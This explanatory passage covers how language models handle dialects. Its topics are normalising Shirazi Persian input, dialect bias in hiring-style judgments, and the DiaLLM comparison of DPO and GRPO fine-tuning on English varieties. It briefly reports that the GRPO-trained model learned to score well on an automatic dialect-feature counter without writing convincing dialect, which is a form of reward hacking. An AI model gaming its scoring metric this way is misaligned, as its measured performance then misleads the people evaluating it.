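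If a program turns a Shirazi message into standard Persian before the chatbot reads it, the chatbot will almost certainly reply in standard Persian. Few people would mind this when asking about bus times, but it matters more to someone who wants help with a song lyric or a message to a grandmother. The rewritten text also no longer shows where the user comes from, which could decide whether Iranian or Afghan rules apply.

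However, in the German and American experiments, models judged people less favourably because of their dialect, and a model cannot do this if it never receives the dialect. An employer who screens applications with a language model might therefore treat regional applicants more fairly by standardising every text first, provided that the rewriter does not introduce errors into their applications.

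*DiaLLM* argues that a model that understands every variety but answers in only one "has not solved the dialect problem; it has hidden half of it". It argues that people should have the option of a reply in dialect, not that every user needs one.

Researchers fine-tuned models on answers that a program had rewritten into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They then compared alignment methods, including DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and GRPO, which has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score best. The GRPO score mostly counted dialect features.

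The usual tests did not show which method produced the most convincing dialect. On a sentiment test in Indian English, the GRPO version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.6% and the DPO version 81.0%. But when two people familiar with Indian English chose the most dialectal of three answers, DPO received half of the 50 votes, and GRPO came last overall. GRPO had learned to score well on the feature counter without writing convincingly.

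Teaching a model a variety this way can weaken its reasoning and turn its output into caricature. After continued pretraining on about 20 million tokens of 18 English varieties, Qwen3-8B's score on a general reasoning test fell from 70.0 to 55.9, and it recovered only after alignment. One Northern British answer gave formal life advice that mentioned "me core values", putting a dialect pronoun into a sentence that a Yorkshire speaker would be unlikely to say.

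The method also depended on a catalogue of 135 grammatical features of English varieties and a program that could insert them. A Persian version would need a similar catalogue and program for Shirazi or Hazaragi, along with speakers of each to judge whether the output sounds natural.
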